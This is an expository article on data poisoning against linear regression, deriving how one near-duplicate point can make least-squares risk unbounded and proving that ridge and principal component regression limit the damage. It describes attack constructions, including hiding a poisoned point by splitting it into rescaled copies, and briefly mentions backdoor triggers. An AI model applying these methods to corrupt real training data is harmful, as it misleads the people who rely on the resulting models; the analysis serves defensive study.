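# Data-poisoning attacks on unregularized least squares, and why regularized estimators resist them

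## Least squares, regularization and poisoned training data

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data from which a statistical model learns. Linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of measured features, is convenient for studying it because the fitted weights have an explicit formula, so one can calculate how a corrupted data point changes them. The most fragile case is a regression with more weights than data points, where ordinary least squares, the standard fitting method, reproduces its training data exactly. *Dimensionality reduction, regularization, and generalization in overparameterized regressions* (Huang, Hogg and Villar, 2020) argues that an attacker can then make the model's later predictions as bad as they like by adding a single point of modest size. The same point does far less damage to ridge regression and principal component regression,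 which constrain the weights.

Regressions of this shape are common. A medical study might record 20,000 gene activities in 200 patients, and a flexible curve-fitting method can generate as many features as its user wants from one measurement. Such regressions also serve as an easier-to-analyze stand-in for large neural networks. In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) describe training regimes in which a network's parameters move so little from their starting values that the network is nearly linear in them. They warn that the correspondence fails outside those regimes.

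### The linear model and its risk

Each training sample consists of a feature vector x with p entries and a label y, a single number. The model assumes

y = xᵀβ + ε,

where β is an unknown vector of p coefficients and ε is random noise, independent of x, with mean zero and variance σ². The features have mean zero and covariance matrix C. Stacking the n training samples gives a data matrix X with n rows and p columns, and a vector Y of n labels. A fitting method turns X and Y into an estimate β̂. Its risk is the expected squared error on a fresh sample (x\*, y\*) from the same source:

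R(β̂) = E[(x\*ᵀβ̂ − y\*)²] = E[(x\*ᵀ(β̂ − β))²] + σ².

No method can remove σ² from the risk, because nobody can predict fresh noise. The rest of the risk is the excess risk. The fresh sample is clean even when an attacker has corrupted the training set, so risk measures the harm to honest users of the model.

Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the coefficients that minimize the summed squared training error ‖Y − Xβ‖². If X has the highest rank its shape allows, the solution is

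β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY when p < n,

β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Y when p > n.

With fewer parameters than samples, there is one best fit, and it usually misses the training labels slightly. A model with more parameters than samples is overparameterized, and infinitely many coefficient vectors then fit the labels exactly. Multiplying the second formula by X returns Y, so it gives one of these exact fits. It is also the shortest, because β̂ lies in the span of the training data (the set of linear combinations of the rows of X), and every other exact fit equals β̂ plus a nonzero vector perpendicular to all those rows, which makes it longer. Hastie and colleagues recall that gradient descent, the stepwise procedure behind most neural-network training, reaches the same solution if it starts from zero and takes small enough steps.

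The excess risk of OLS is the sum of a squared bias and a variance. Averaged over the noise in the training labels, β̂ equals Πβ, where Π projects onto the span of the training data. The missing part of β, which lies outside the span, produces the squared bias βᵀ(I − Π)C(I − Π)β. The bias is zero when p ≤ n, since the span then fills the feature space. The variance comes from the effect of the label noise on β̂. Poisoning with one added point increases the risk mainly through the variance.

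### Nearly parallel data and small singular values

Suppose two samples have almost parallel feature vectors, (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), and both labels equal 1. The exact fit is β̂ = (1, 0). If noise raises the second label to 1.1, the first coefficient must still be 1 to fit the first sample, so the second coefficient must rise to 10 to add 0.1 through a feature of size 0.01. The prediction for a new sample (0, 1) then moves from 0 to 10. Adding a third feature that equals zero in both samples makes the problem overparameterized but doesn't change these results, because the minimum-norm fit gives that feature a coefficient of zero.

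Singular values measure this fragility. Any data matrix can be decomposed as X = Σᵢ sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where the vᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors in feature space, the uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors with one entry per sample, and each singular value sᵢ is the amount by which X stretches vᵢ. In the example, one singular value is about 1.41, along the direction the two samples share, and the other is about 0.007, along the direction in which they barely differ. Their ratio, about 200, is the condition number of X.

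Fitting has to undo the stretching, so it divides by the singular values. McKelvey (2023), in *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon*, writes OLS in this form for both regimes at once:

β̂ = Σᵢ (1/sᵢ)(uᵢᵀY)vᵢ.

The label noise enters through uᵢᵀY. It has variance σ² along each uᵢ and no correlation between different ones, so the division by sᵢ turns into a division by sᵢ² in the variance:

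variance = σ² Σᵢ (vᵢᵀCvᵢ)/sᵢ².

If the fresh features are uncorrelated with unit variance, the two-sample example has a variance of 20,001σ², and all but about 0.5σ² comes from the small singular value. The numerator also matters, because a tiny singular value does no harm if fresh samples never vary along its direction vᵢ. An attacker who wants to raise the risk must therefore find a direction in which fresh samples vary.

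### Double descent

Small singular values also arise without an attacker. For Gaussian features and p < n − 1, the expected variance of OLS is exactly σ²p/(n − p − 1), as restated in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Double Descent for Linear Regression with Random Projections* (Bach, 2024). With 100 samples, the excess risk is about 1.02σ² for 50 features, 10σ² for 90 features, and 98σ² for 98 features.

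Beyond p = n the error comes down again. Hastie and colleagues computed the limit as n and p grow together with p/n approaching a constant γ, for uncorrelated features of unit variance. The excess risk tends to σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1, and to ‖β‖²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ > 1. In the second expression the first term is bias and the other is variance. With ‖β‖² = 5 and σ² = 1, so that a model which always predicts zero has an excess risk of 5, the formulas give:

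| p/n | Squared bias | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10.00 | 10.45 |
| 1.8 | 2.22 | 1.25 | 3.47 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 0.11 | 4.61 |

This curve, which falls a second time after its peak, is called double descent. Belkin and colleagues popularized it in 2019, but *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) cites a 1989 paper as possibly the first demonstration in minimum-norm linear regression.

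McKelvey explains the position of the peak with a standard theorem on singular values. Adding a feature (a column of X) cannot raise the smallest singular value while p < n, and cannot lower it once p ≥ n. The smallest singular value is therefore at its lowest when p = n, where the variance is usually largest. However, *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023) constructs two cases with a peak at p < n. The second descent also does not always reach a low error, and in the table the best error by far is to the left of the peak. Hastie and colleagues found minima to the right of the peak when the fitted features miss part of the true signal, or when many features all reflect a few hidden variables.

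An overparameterized OLS fit can predict well on clean data, but this accuracy is not evidence of robustness, because it depends on singular values that an attacker may be able to change.

### Ridge regression and principal component regression

Ridge regression minimizes ‖Y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖² for some chosen λ > 0, which gives β̂ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY. It replaces each factor 1/sᵢ in the OLS formula by sᵢ/(sᵢ² + λ), which is close to 1/sᵢ when sᵢ is large and close to zero when sᵢ is very small. In the two-sample example with λ = 0.1, the factor for the small singular value drops from 141 to 0.07, while the factor for the large one only drops from 0.71 to 0.67. The price is some bias, because ridge shrinks real signal along with noise and no longer fits the training labels exactly. As λ goes to zero, ridge turns back into OLS. (Huang and colleagues, like Hastie and colleagues, write the penalty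 so that their λ corresponds to λ/n here.)

Principal component regression (PCR) finds the k directions in which the training features vary most, with k smaller than both n and p, and then runs least squares on those directions. It keeps the k largest singular values unchanged and discards the rest. If the k-th singular value is itself small, PCR retains the instability it was supposed to remove. The directions come from the training data, so a poisoned point could in principle change them. Huang and colleagues discuss an "oracle" version that uses the true population directions instead, but its risk still peaks, now when k is close to n, because the reduced data matrix can have tiny singular values of its own.

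Both methods were in use long before poisoning became a concern, and both help with clean data. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) shows that a well-tuned ridge penalty can remove the peak. In the setting of the table, Hastie and colleagues found that the best-tuned ridge fit beats minimum-norm OLS at every ratio p/n. But they also found that when many features reflect a few hidden variables and p is far larger than n, the best λ for clean data approaches zero, where ridge and OLS coincide. Tuning λ for accuracy alone may therefore give little protection against poisoning.

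### Kinds of poisoning

Poisoning happens before or during training and changes β̂, so it can affect every prediction. An attack at test time instead perturbs an input to a finished model. Changing x\* to x\* + δ moves that prediction by δᵀβ̂, which is at most ‖δ‖·‖β̂‖, and leaves every other prediction unchanged. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) notes that the US standards agency NIST also classes poisoning as a training-time attack. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) sorts known attacks along seven dimensions, but most results for linear regression depend on a shorter list of attack properties.

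Some attackers can only add rows to X, while others can also change or remove existing ones. An added-point attack with features x₀ turns XᵀX into XᵀX + x₀x₀ᵀ. When p ≤ n, this cannot lower any singular value of X, because ‖Xv‖² grows by (x₀ᵀv)² ≥ 0 for every direction v. When p > n, a new row outside the span of the old ones creates an additional nonzero singular value, which can be arbitrarily small. An alteration attack can lower singular values even when p ≤ n, by editing or deleting rows so that the remaining data are nearly parallel.

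The damage also depends on whether the attacker controls features or labels. A label-only attack leaves X unchanged. Since OLS is linear in Y, changing the labels by a vector Δ moves β̂ by at most ‖Δ‖ divided by the smallest nonzero singular value of X. The damage may be large, but it stays proportional to the size of the change. An attacker who controls features can shrink that singular value and so raise the bound.

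Huang and colleagues limit the size of the corruption by capping both the length of the added feature vector and the size of the added label at a strength ε. Any claim that regularization resists poisoning requires some cap on the label, because ridge regression is also linear in the labels. For a fixed λ and fixed nonzero features x₀, an attacker who can raise the added label y₀ without limit can move the ridge coefficients without limit. The same is true of PCR unless x₀ is perpendicular to all the directions PCR keeps. With OLS, however, even a point with small features and a small label may be enough to move the coefficients arbitrarily far.

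Attackers also differ in their goals. Indiscriminate poisoning raises the overall error on fresh data, which risk measures directly. Targeted poisoning aims at particular inputs. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) treats the backdoor attack as a special case of targeted poisoning, in which the attacker plants a trigger pattern in the training data and the model errs only on inputs that carry it. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) separates backdoors from purely training-time attacks because the attacker also needs access at test time to put the trigger on an input. Ordinary fresh samples rarely contain the trigger, so a backdoored regression can have low risk. A proof that ridge keeps the risk bounded therefore does not show whether it resists backdoors.

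A tailored attack exploits the formula of one estimator. If ridge outperforms OLS on data poisoned with a point designed to break OLS, that result does not show how ridge would perform against a point designed to break ridge.

### The claim of Huang, Hogg and Villar

The central claim is that when there are more features than training points (p > n), adding one point of bounded size can drive the risk of ordinary least squares to infinity if the point's feature vector is very close to the span of the training data but not in it. Ridge regression resists this attack, and so does principal component regression with k components if the k-th largest eigenvalue of XᵀX is much greater than the attack strength.

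The first version of the paper, from November 2020, gives a short derivation of the attack and describes its effect in the underparameterized regime as limited. Huang and colleagues posted a revised version in October 2021, in which they state the results as formal propositions and acknowledge that underparameterized OLS can also be vulnerable when XᵀX has a very small eigenvalue. The *SIAM Journal on Mathematics of Data Science* published the paper in 2022. In both versions, they acknowledge that they tailored the attack to OLS. They leave attacks tailored to the regularized methods as an open problem, but conjecture that arbitrarily large risk is much harder to achieve there. Whether regularized regression resists poisoning therefore depends on the case. The paper's argument concerns one added point with capped features and label, designed against OLS to raise overall error.

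## One added point: the proof that the error of least squares has no upper limit

If nothing limits a record's size, a single bad record can make the error of least squares arbitrarily large in any dimension. The breakdown point, a term from robust statistics, measures this weakness. *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data* (Werner, 2026) defines it as the smallest share of samples that must change to make the length of the estimate arbitrarily large. For least squares on n samples, that share is 1/n.

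Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, constructs such a point for any target vector b. Let g be minus the gradient, at b, of half the summed squared error on the honest data. An added point with features g and label bᵀg − 1 contributes gradient g at b, which cancels the honest gradient, so b minimizes the poisoned training error. When p > n, many vectors minimize it, and the shortest is the projection of b onto the span of the honest data. A distant target generally needs a point with very large features, and Hoang notes that limiting the feature vectors blocks the construction. Huang, Hogg and Villar impose such a limit, but it does not protect OLS once p > n.

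### The definition and the claim

In their Definition 1, Huang and colleagues let the attacker append one row x₀ᵀ to X and one entry y₀ to Y, with the caps ‖x₀‖ ≤ ε and |y₀| ≤ ε. The caps are separate because features and labels may have different units. Let X̃ and Ỹ be the poisoned data and β̃ the OLS fit to them. In the definition, the attacker's goal is to maximize ‖Ỹ − X̃β‖².

That objective is a training error, and it cannot measure the harm that the paper later proves. If β is the fitted vector, the objective is zero whenever the new row lies outside the span of the old ones, because OLS then fits all n + 1 labels exactly. If β is the true vector, the attacker controls only the term (y₀ − x₀ᵀβ)², which is at most ε²(1 + ‖β‖)². The surrounding text describes the goal as a large increase in test risk, and Proposition 2 is about that risk.

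Proposition 2 states the paper's central claim formally. For p > n, x₀ can be split into a part in the span of the training data and a part r perpendicular to it. The risk of β̃ tends to infinity as r shrinks to zero. The cap ε does almost nothing to prevent this, since a point of any permitted length can lie as close to the span as the attacker wants.

### The proof and the exact update

Huang and colleagues start from the OLS formula for p > n, which is β̃ = X̃ᵀ(X̃X̃ᵀ)⁻¹Ỹ. The matrix to invert has four blocks:

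X̃X̃ᵀ = [ XXᵀ, Xx₀ ; x₀ᵀXᵀ, x₀ᵀx₀ ].

The standard formula for inverting a matrix in blocks puts 1/h in the lower right corner of the inverse, where

h = x₀ᵀ(I − Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X)x₀ = ‖r‖².

The matrix in parentheses projects onto the directions perpendicular to the span, so h is the squared length of r. The other three blocks also contain 1/h. Huang and colleagues then take a linear combination of the training rows, add a little noise, rescale the result to length ε, and let the noise shrink. This sends h to zero and 1/h to infinity, and they conclude that the risk goes to infinity too.

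This skips a step. Huge entries in the inverse could cancel when one multiplies by X̃ᵀ and Ỹ, and some of them do. Let w = (XXᵀ)⁻¹Xx₀. The full inverse is

(X̃X̃ᵀ)⁻¹ = [ (XXᵀ)⁻¹ + wwᵀ/h, −w/h ; −wᵀ/h, 1/h ].

Since wᵀY = x₀ᵀβ̂ and x₀ − Xᵀw = r, the multiplication gives

β̃ = β̂ + r(y₀ − x₀ᵀβ̂)/h.

We can check this without the block inverse. The correction is perpendicular to every old row, so it does not change the old fitted labels. Because x₀ᵀr = h, it moves the prediction at x₀ exactly to y₀. Since β̃ also lies in the span of the enlarged data, it is the shortest exact fit.

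Write e = y₀ − x₀ᵀβ̂ for the residual, the gap between the added label and the clean model's prediction at x₀. Since r has length √h, the coefficients move by |e|/√h, which is less than the 1/h in the inverse might suggest. *Distribution Free Uncertainty for the Minimum Norm Solution of Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2021) uses the same recursion to decide when a minimum-norm prediction deserves trust. The correction is perpendicular to β̂, so

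‖β̃‖² = ‖β̂‖² + e²/h,

and for a point close to the span, even a slight departure from the model's own prediction makes the norm jump.

The effect on risk follows by substituting β̃ into the definition of excess risk:

excess risk of β̃ = excess risk of β̂ + (2e/h)·rᵀC(β̂ − β) + τ²e²/h, where τ² = rᵀCr/h.

Here τ² is the population variance of the features along the direction of r, and the last term dominates when h is small. The square root of the excess risk satisfies the triangle inequality, so its poisoned value is at least τ|e|/√h minus its clean value. Proposition 2 therefore holds as long as neither e nor τ shrinks to zero along with h. The condition on τ is the familiar requirement that new samples vary along the direction the attacker exploits.

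The block inverse also links the attack to singular values. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at least each of its diagonal entries, so the largest eigenvalue of (X̃X̃ᵀ)⁻¹ is at least 1/h. That eigenvalue equals 1/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of X̃, so σ is at most √h. The attacker has created a tiny singular value of the kind that also causes the double-descent peak.

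### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the training set has one sample, x₁ = (1, 0) with y₁ = 1. The true coefficients are β = (1, 0), the labels have no noise, and the features of fresh samples are uncorrelated and have unit variance. OLS returns β exactly, so the excess risk is zero.

The attacker adds x₀ = (1, δ) with y₀ = 0. The off-span part is (0, δ), so h = δ². The clean model predicts 1 at x₀, so e = −1, and the update gives

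β̃ = (1, 0) + (0, δ)·(−1)/δ² = (1, −1/δ).

The excess risk is 1/δ².

| δ | Fitted coefficients | Smallest nonzero singular value | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 0.62 | 1 |
| 0.1 | (1, −10) | 0.071 | 100 |
| 0.01 | (1, −100) | 0.0071 | 10,000 |
| 0 | (0.5, 0) | 1.41 | 0.25 |

A model that always predicts zero has an excess risk of 1 here. At δ = 0.01, the poisoned fit's excess risk is ten thousand times as large, even though the added point is only slightly longer than the honest one and has a smaller label.

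Although the poisoned data set has as many samples as features, the example also works away from the double-descent peak. As in the earlier two-sample example, adding features that equal zero in both samples doesn't change the result, provided that their true coefficients are also zero. Ridge and PCR with one component keep the error bounded in the same example, as derived in the next section.

### Near-duplicate records

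The two rows in the example are near-duplicates with conflicting labels. Any such pair forces large coefficients. If two records lie a distance t apart and their labels differ by Δ, an exact fit must satisfy (x₀ − x₁)ᵀβ̃ = Δ, so

‖β̃‖ ≥ |Δ|/t.

This bound applies to every exact fit, including those with a larger norm than the minimum-norm one. The weakness comes from fitting the labels exactly, so choosing a different exact fit would not remove it.

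An attacker therefore needs very little knowledge. The construction in the proof of Proposition 2 uses combinations of the training rows, but a near-duplicate requires only one row, which could be a record the attacker contributed earlier. The attacker copies it, changes a feature slightly and submits it with a different label.

Errors this large can also occur without an attacker. A hospital might enter a patient twice, with a small rounding difference in one measurement and two different outcomes. Software that fills missing values with zeros could also produce a row that is all zeros except for one tiny entry. Such a row is close to the span of any data set, because the zero vector belongs to every span. In the example, adding (0, δ) with label 1 gives the coefficients (1, 1/δ) and the same excess risk of 1/δ².

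### When the damage disappears

The error does not blow up when h is exactly 0, as the last row of the table shows. In that case x₀ equals x₁, so no coefficient vector can fit both labels. OLS fits their average, and the added row creates no new singular value. The excess risk is 0.25 for an exact copy but grows without limit as a near copy approaches the original. Deleting exact duplicates therefore does not protect a data set. On a real computer the error does have a limit, because numerical routines for OLS usually treat singular values below some tolerance as zero, but with typical tolerances this limit is very high.

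The attack's effect also depends on the label. Suppose that all training labels are free of noise and the attacker gives the true label, y₀ = x₀ᵀβ. The clean estimate is then Πβ, and the residual is e = rᵀβ, which is at most √h·‖β‖ in magnitude. Because this bound shrinks in proportion to √h, the coefficients move by at most ‖β‖ however close the point is to the span. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correctly labeled point cannot raise the excess risk.

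Ordinary label noise removes this protection. The clean estimate β̂ then inherits noise from the training labels, and the variance of its prediction at x₀ is

σ²·x₀ᵀ(XᵀX)⁺x₀,

where ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which inverts only the nonzero singular values. No choice of y₀ can push the expected value of e² below this variance. If σ² > 0 and the part of x₀ inside the span does not shrink to zero, the expected risk goes to infinity for every label, which supports a remark in the proof by Huang and colleagues that y₀ can be arbitrary. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that both labels are truthful but carry noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected excess risk is then about 2σ²/δ², or 200 at δ = 0.01. An attacker who chooses the features can do unlimited damage with an honestly measured label.

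Clean data can do some damage in the same way. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, describes a regime with p > n where extra honest samples raise the test risk of the minimum-norm fit, because the variance grows faster than the bias falls. The update formula gives the size of each effect for a single sample. When C is the identity and the new label is truthful with the usual noise, adding x₀ changes the expected excess risk by

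−(rᵀβ)²/h + σ²(1 + x₀ᵀ(XᵀX)⁺x₀)/h.

The first term is the reduction in squared bias, and it never exceeds ‖β‖². The second is the increase in variance, and it has no upper limit. Averaging over Gaussian samples turns the expression into

−‖β‖²/p + σ²(p − 1)/((p − n − 1)(p − n − 2))

for p > n + 2. With 1,000 features, ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.01, an additional honest sample helps on average until n reaches about 900, and hurts after that. At n = 990 it adds about 0.14 to the excess risk. Honest samples become harmful only as n approaches p, whereas an attacker who chooses x₀ can make one harmful at any n below p.

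### How unusual the poisoned point looks

If the features are independent standard Gaussians, the squared off-span length h of a fresh sample follows a chi-square distribution with p − n degrees of freedom, which has mean p − n and standard deviation √(2(p − n)). With 100 samples and 200 features, h is typically about 100, give or take 14, and fewer than one clean sample in 10,000 has an h below 50. Anyone who computed h would immediately notice an attack with h = 0.01. If an attacker has to keep h within the normal range, the harm is limited, because e²/h is then modest for any capped point.

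The i-th diagonal entry of (X̃X̃ᵀ)⁻¹ is one over the squared distance between row i and the span of the other rows, so a defender can get this distance for every row from one matrix. But a small distance does not identify the poisoned row. In the two-dimensional example, the squared distance is δ² for the poisoned row and δ²/(1 + δ²) for the clean one, which are nearly equal. If the attacker builds x₀ from a random combination of all the training rows, as Huang and colleagues do, then every row in the combination has a small distance.

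Small values of h also occur naturally in some data. When p = n + 1, about 8% of unpoisoned Gaussian samples have h below 0.01, which also helps explain why OLS is so unstable near p = n. Strongly correlated features tend to make h small too, but fresh samples then also vary little along r, so τ² is small and the harm, which depends on τ²/h, may be limited. A defender should therefore compare h with the normal variance along r.

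The size of a point is a poor predictor of the harm it does. Werner simulated regressions with 50 training samples and between 5 and 5,000 features, each with a standard deviation of 1 before contamination. In 10%, 25% or 50% of the training rows, he added 100 to a randomly chosen tenth of the entries. Over 500 repetitions with independent, centered features, the test error of the minimum-norm fit stayed close to its error on clean data. The update formula may explain this for p > n: large changes in random directions make the off-span part long, so h is large and the corrupted rows have little influence on the other directions. When the features were correlated, the agreement was weaker, and the error at 5,000 features was considerably higher with contamination than without. Even so, these gross errors, which a simple plot would reveal, did much less harm than a single inconspicuous point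 near the span can do.

### Fewer parameters than samples

An added point cannot do unlimited damage when p ≤ n and X has full column rank. Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, give the exact update for this case. With A = (XᵀX)⁻¹,

β̃ = β̂ + Ax₀(y₀ − x₀ᵀβ̂)/(1 + x₀ᵀAx₀).

The denominator is at least 1, whereas the h in the overparameterized formula can be arbitrarily close to zero. This leads to a simple bound. Let s be the smallest singular value of X and let z = A^(1/2)x₀. The length of Ax₀ is at most ‖z‖/s, the denominator is 1 + ‖z‖², and ‖z‖/(1 + ‖z‖²) never exceeds 1/2. Hence

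‖β̃ − β̂‖ ≤ |e|/(2s).

If s = 0.1 and the residual is 1, no added point can move the coefficients by more than 5. The same bound holds when p > n and h = 0, with s as the smallest nonzero singular value.

Contrary to this bound, Huang and colleagues claim in Proposition 3 that underparameterized OLS is arbitrarily sensitive to the attack if the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX is below the attack strength ε. Their proof relies on the claim that the added row can push the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX + x₀x₀ᵀ arbitrarily close to zero. The proof fails as written because, as explained earlier, an added row cannot lower any singular value when p ≤ n (a case of Weyl's inequality). The proposition also fails for a fixed data set, because |e| is at most ε(1 + ‖β̂‖) and s is a fixed positive number, so the damage is finite.

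A weaker version of the proposition is true. The possible damage grows without limit across a series of data sets whose smallest singular value, s, tends to zero, although it is bounded for each data set. An attacker who places x₀ along the weakest direction of the data, with length s, moves the coefficients by exactly |e|/(2s). The cap permits this when s ≤ ε, so ε should be compared with s, or ε² with the smallest eigenvalue. Label noise alone already adds a variance proportional to σ²/s² in the weakest direction, so a regression with a very small s is usually unreliable even without an attack.

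Li and colleagues study an attacker with a different goal, which is to change one chosen coefficient and so mislead people about the importance of a feature. They cap the combined length of (x₀, y₀) at a budget η. Finding the best point is a non-convex problem, but they reduce it to computing an eigenvector and obtain the exact optimum. In a later version of the paper, Li and colleagues work out the special case XᵀX = I, in which the largest possible changes to coefficient i, downward and upward, are

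(η²/(2(1 + η²)))·(−β̂ᵢ ± √(1 + η² + ‖β̂‖²)).

Both are finite for every budget, but they can still matter in practice. On 536 records of stock returns, with seven international indexes as features, one optimal point with η = 0.2 greatly changed the targeted coefficient, far more than the best of 10,000 random points of the same size did.

Li and colleagues also describe a way to hide the attack. The attacker replaces the poisoned point with K copies and divides each copy's features and label by √K. The fit is exactly the same, but each copy looks less like an outlier. This also works when p > n, because the rescaled copies impose the same equation on the coefficients as the original point. A cap on the size of each record therefore protects less if the attacker can submit many records.

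### Changing existing rows

Weyl's inequality does not constrain attackers in this way if they can edit the training data. Li and colleagues consider an attacker who replaces X with X + cdᵀ, where c and d are vectors and the Frobenius norm of cdᵀ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most η. This rank-one modification can change a single entry, rewrite or delete a sample, or delete a feature. The attacker does not change the labels.

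They prove that the attacker can push the targeted coefficient past any bound once η reaches the smallest singular value s of X. Let u and v be the left and right unit singular vectors for s. Adding −(1 − κ)s·uvᵀ to X lowers that singular value from s to κs and leaves the others unchanged. The OLS coefficient along v is then uᵀY/(κs), which grows without limit as κ approaches zero if uᵀY is nonzero. The coefficient of any feature with a nonzero entry in v grows with it, as does the risk if fresh samples vary along v. At κ = 0, the singular value is zero and the blow-up disappears, just as it does at h = 0 for an added point.

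A small example with more samples than features shows the difference between editing a point and adding one. Take the samples (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1) with labels 1, 1 and 0.1, true coefficients (1, 1) and uncorrelated features of unit variance. OLS recovers the coefficients exactly. An attacker who changes the third sample's second feature from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the second coefficient from 1 to 100 and the excess risk from 0 to 9,801. Adding a point with a residual of 1 to the original data could raise the excess risk to at most 25.

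The result on unlimited damage does not carry over to an attacker who adds a row. Adding a row is also a rank-one modification, because one can append a row of zeros to X and then fill it in. But the vector c can then be nonzero only in the new row's entry, so the attacker cannot cancel the weak direction in the existing rows.

Deleting rows gives the attacker fewer options than editing them freely, but it can be enough. Removing (0, 1) from the three samples (1, 0), (1, 0.01) and (0, 1) leaves the nearly parallel pair discussed earlier, and the smallest singular value falls from about 1 to about 0.007.

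## Proofs that ridge and principal component regression limit the damage

Ridge regression and PCR avoid dividing by the tiny singular values that an added point can create, as long as the user sets λ or k sensibly. For ridge, this limits the damage that any attack on the features can do.

### Ridge regression

Ridge multiplies each label component uᵢᵀY by sᵢ/(sᵢ² + λ). Since (sᵢ − √λ)² ≥ 0, the denominator is at least 2sᵢ√λ, so the factor is at most 1/(2√λ) for any value of sᵢ. The uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors, and therefore

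‖β̂‖ ≤ ‖Y‖/(2√λ).

The feature matrix X does not appear on the right-hand side, so the same bound holds even if an attacker has added rows to X, edited it or written all of it.

A bound on the risk follows directly. Let c₁ be the largest eigenvalue of C, which is the variance of fresh features along their most variable direction. Then

excess risk ≤ c₁(‖β̂‖ + ‖β‖)² ≤ c₁(‖Y‖/(2√λ) + ‖β‖)².

Poisoning replaces Y with Ỹ. If the attacker adds one label of size at most ε, then ‖Ỹ‖² ≤ ‖Y‖² + ε². So if λ is fixed and the labels are bounded, no attack on the features can make the risk unbounded. The argument holds however large the features are, but it fails for unbounded labels, which the next section covers.

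An attacker with full control of X can reach this limit on the norm. Setting X = √λ·uvᵀ, with u = Y/‖Y‖ and v any unit vector, gives a coefficient vector of length ‖Y‖/(2√λ) in the direction v. But the bound is too pessimistic for an attacker who can add only one point, because ‖Y‖ grows with the number of honest samples.

A better bound comes from treating ridge as OLS with extra data. The penalty λ‖β‖² equals the squared error on p fictitious samples, one per feature, each with a single nonzero entry √λ and the label zero. The enlarged data set has full column rank and no singular value below √λ. The earlier bound for added points in the case p ≤ n therefore applies, with √λ in place of the smallest singular value:

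‖β̃ − β̂‖ ≤ |e|/(2√λ), where e = y₀ − x₀ᵀβ̂.

Here β̂ is the clean ridge fit, and the caps on the added point keep |e| below ε(1 + ‖β̂‖). The square root of the excess risk rises by at most √c₁·|e|/(2√λ). For several added points, the same argument holds with the square root of the summed squared residuals in place of |e|, so K points with similar residuals can shift the coefficients by at most √K times the limit for one point. If the user raises λ in proportion to n, the largest shift from one point shrinks like 1/√n.

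When p > n, an attacker who knows λ can also reach the one-point bound by placing x₀ perpendicular to the training data with length √λ, if the cap allows that length. The coefficients then move by exactly |y₀|/(2√λ). By contrast, the point that breaks OLS lies close to the span of the training data.

### Principal component regression

PCR multiplies uᵢᵀY by 1/sᵢ for the k largest singular values and by zero for the others, so

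‖β̂‖ ≤ ‖Y‖/s_k.

This bound does depend on X, through s_k, but an added row cannot lower s_k. The k-th singular value is the largest number t for which some k-dimensional subspace satisfies ‖Xv‖ ≥ t‖v‖ for all its vectors v. An added row never makes Xv shorter, so any subspace that passes this test for X also passes it for X̃. Hence the k-th singular value of X̃ is at least s_k, which is part of the interlacing theorem for singular values. The poisoned PCR fit satisfies

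‖β̃‖ ≤ ‖Ỹ‖/s_k,

with s_k taken from the clean data. If k is fixed and no larger than the rank of the clean data, s_k is positive and the bound is finite. It holds for any number of added rows with features of any size, and the bound on excess risk follows as it did for ridge. When p > n, the attack on OLS creates an extra singular value in position n + 1, which PCR with k ≤ n discards.

Most software subtracts the mean of each feature before PCR. An added row changes those means, but the result still holds. If x̄ is the clean mean, adding the row x₀ adds (n/(n + 1))(x₀ − x̄)(x₀ − x̄)ᵀ to the centered version of XᵀX, which cannot lower any eigenvalue. Rescaling every feature to unit variance is riskier, because a point with one huge entry inflates that feature's standard deviation. The rescaling then shrinks the feature in all the clean samples, and s_k can fall. Capping the feature values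 limits this effect.

The bound is useful only if s_k is also reasonably large. Huang and colleagues analyze Gaussian features whose effective rank, the total variance divided by c₁, is much smaller than n. Then s_k² is close to n·c_k, where c_k is the k-th largest eigenvalue of C, provided c_k is not too small. The bound on the coefficients is then roughly the root-mean-square label divided by √c_k, regardless of the number of features. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, the effective rank is p, so this estimate does not apply when p > n.

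### The two-dimensional example under ridge and PCR

The earlier example had one honest sample, (1, 0) with label 1, and true coefficients (1, 0). For the near-duplicate (1, δ) with label 0, ridge gives

β̃ = (δ² + λ, −δ)/(δ²(1 + λ) + λ(2 + λ)).

As δ goes to zero, the second coefficient now also goes to zero, whereas under OLS it goes to minus infinity. The table shows the excess risk for this attack and for two points designed against the regularized methods.

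| Added point | Label | OLS | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | PCR, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0.008 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| (1, 0.1) | 0 | 100 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0.01) | 0 | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| (0, 0.316) | 1 | 10 | 2.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1.1) | 1.1 | 1 | 0.86 | 2 |

The near-duplicates still somewhat harm ridge and PCR, because both methods roughly average the two conflicting labels. The near-duplicate that harms ridge most has δ of about 0.41 and gives it an excess risk of 1.18, slightly worse than always predicting zero.

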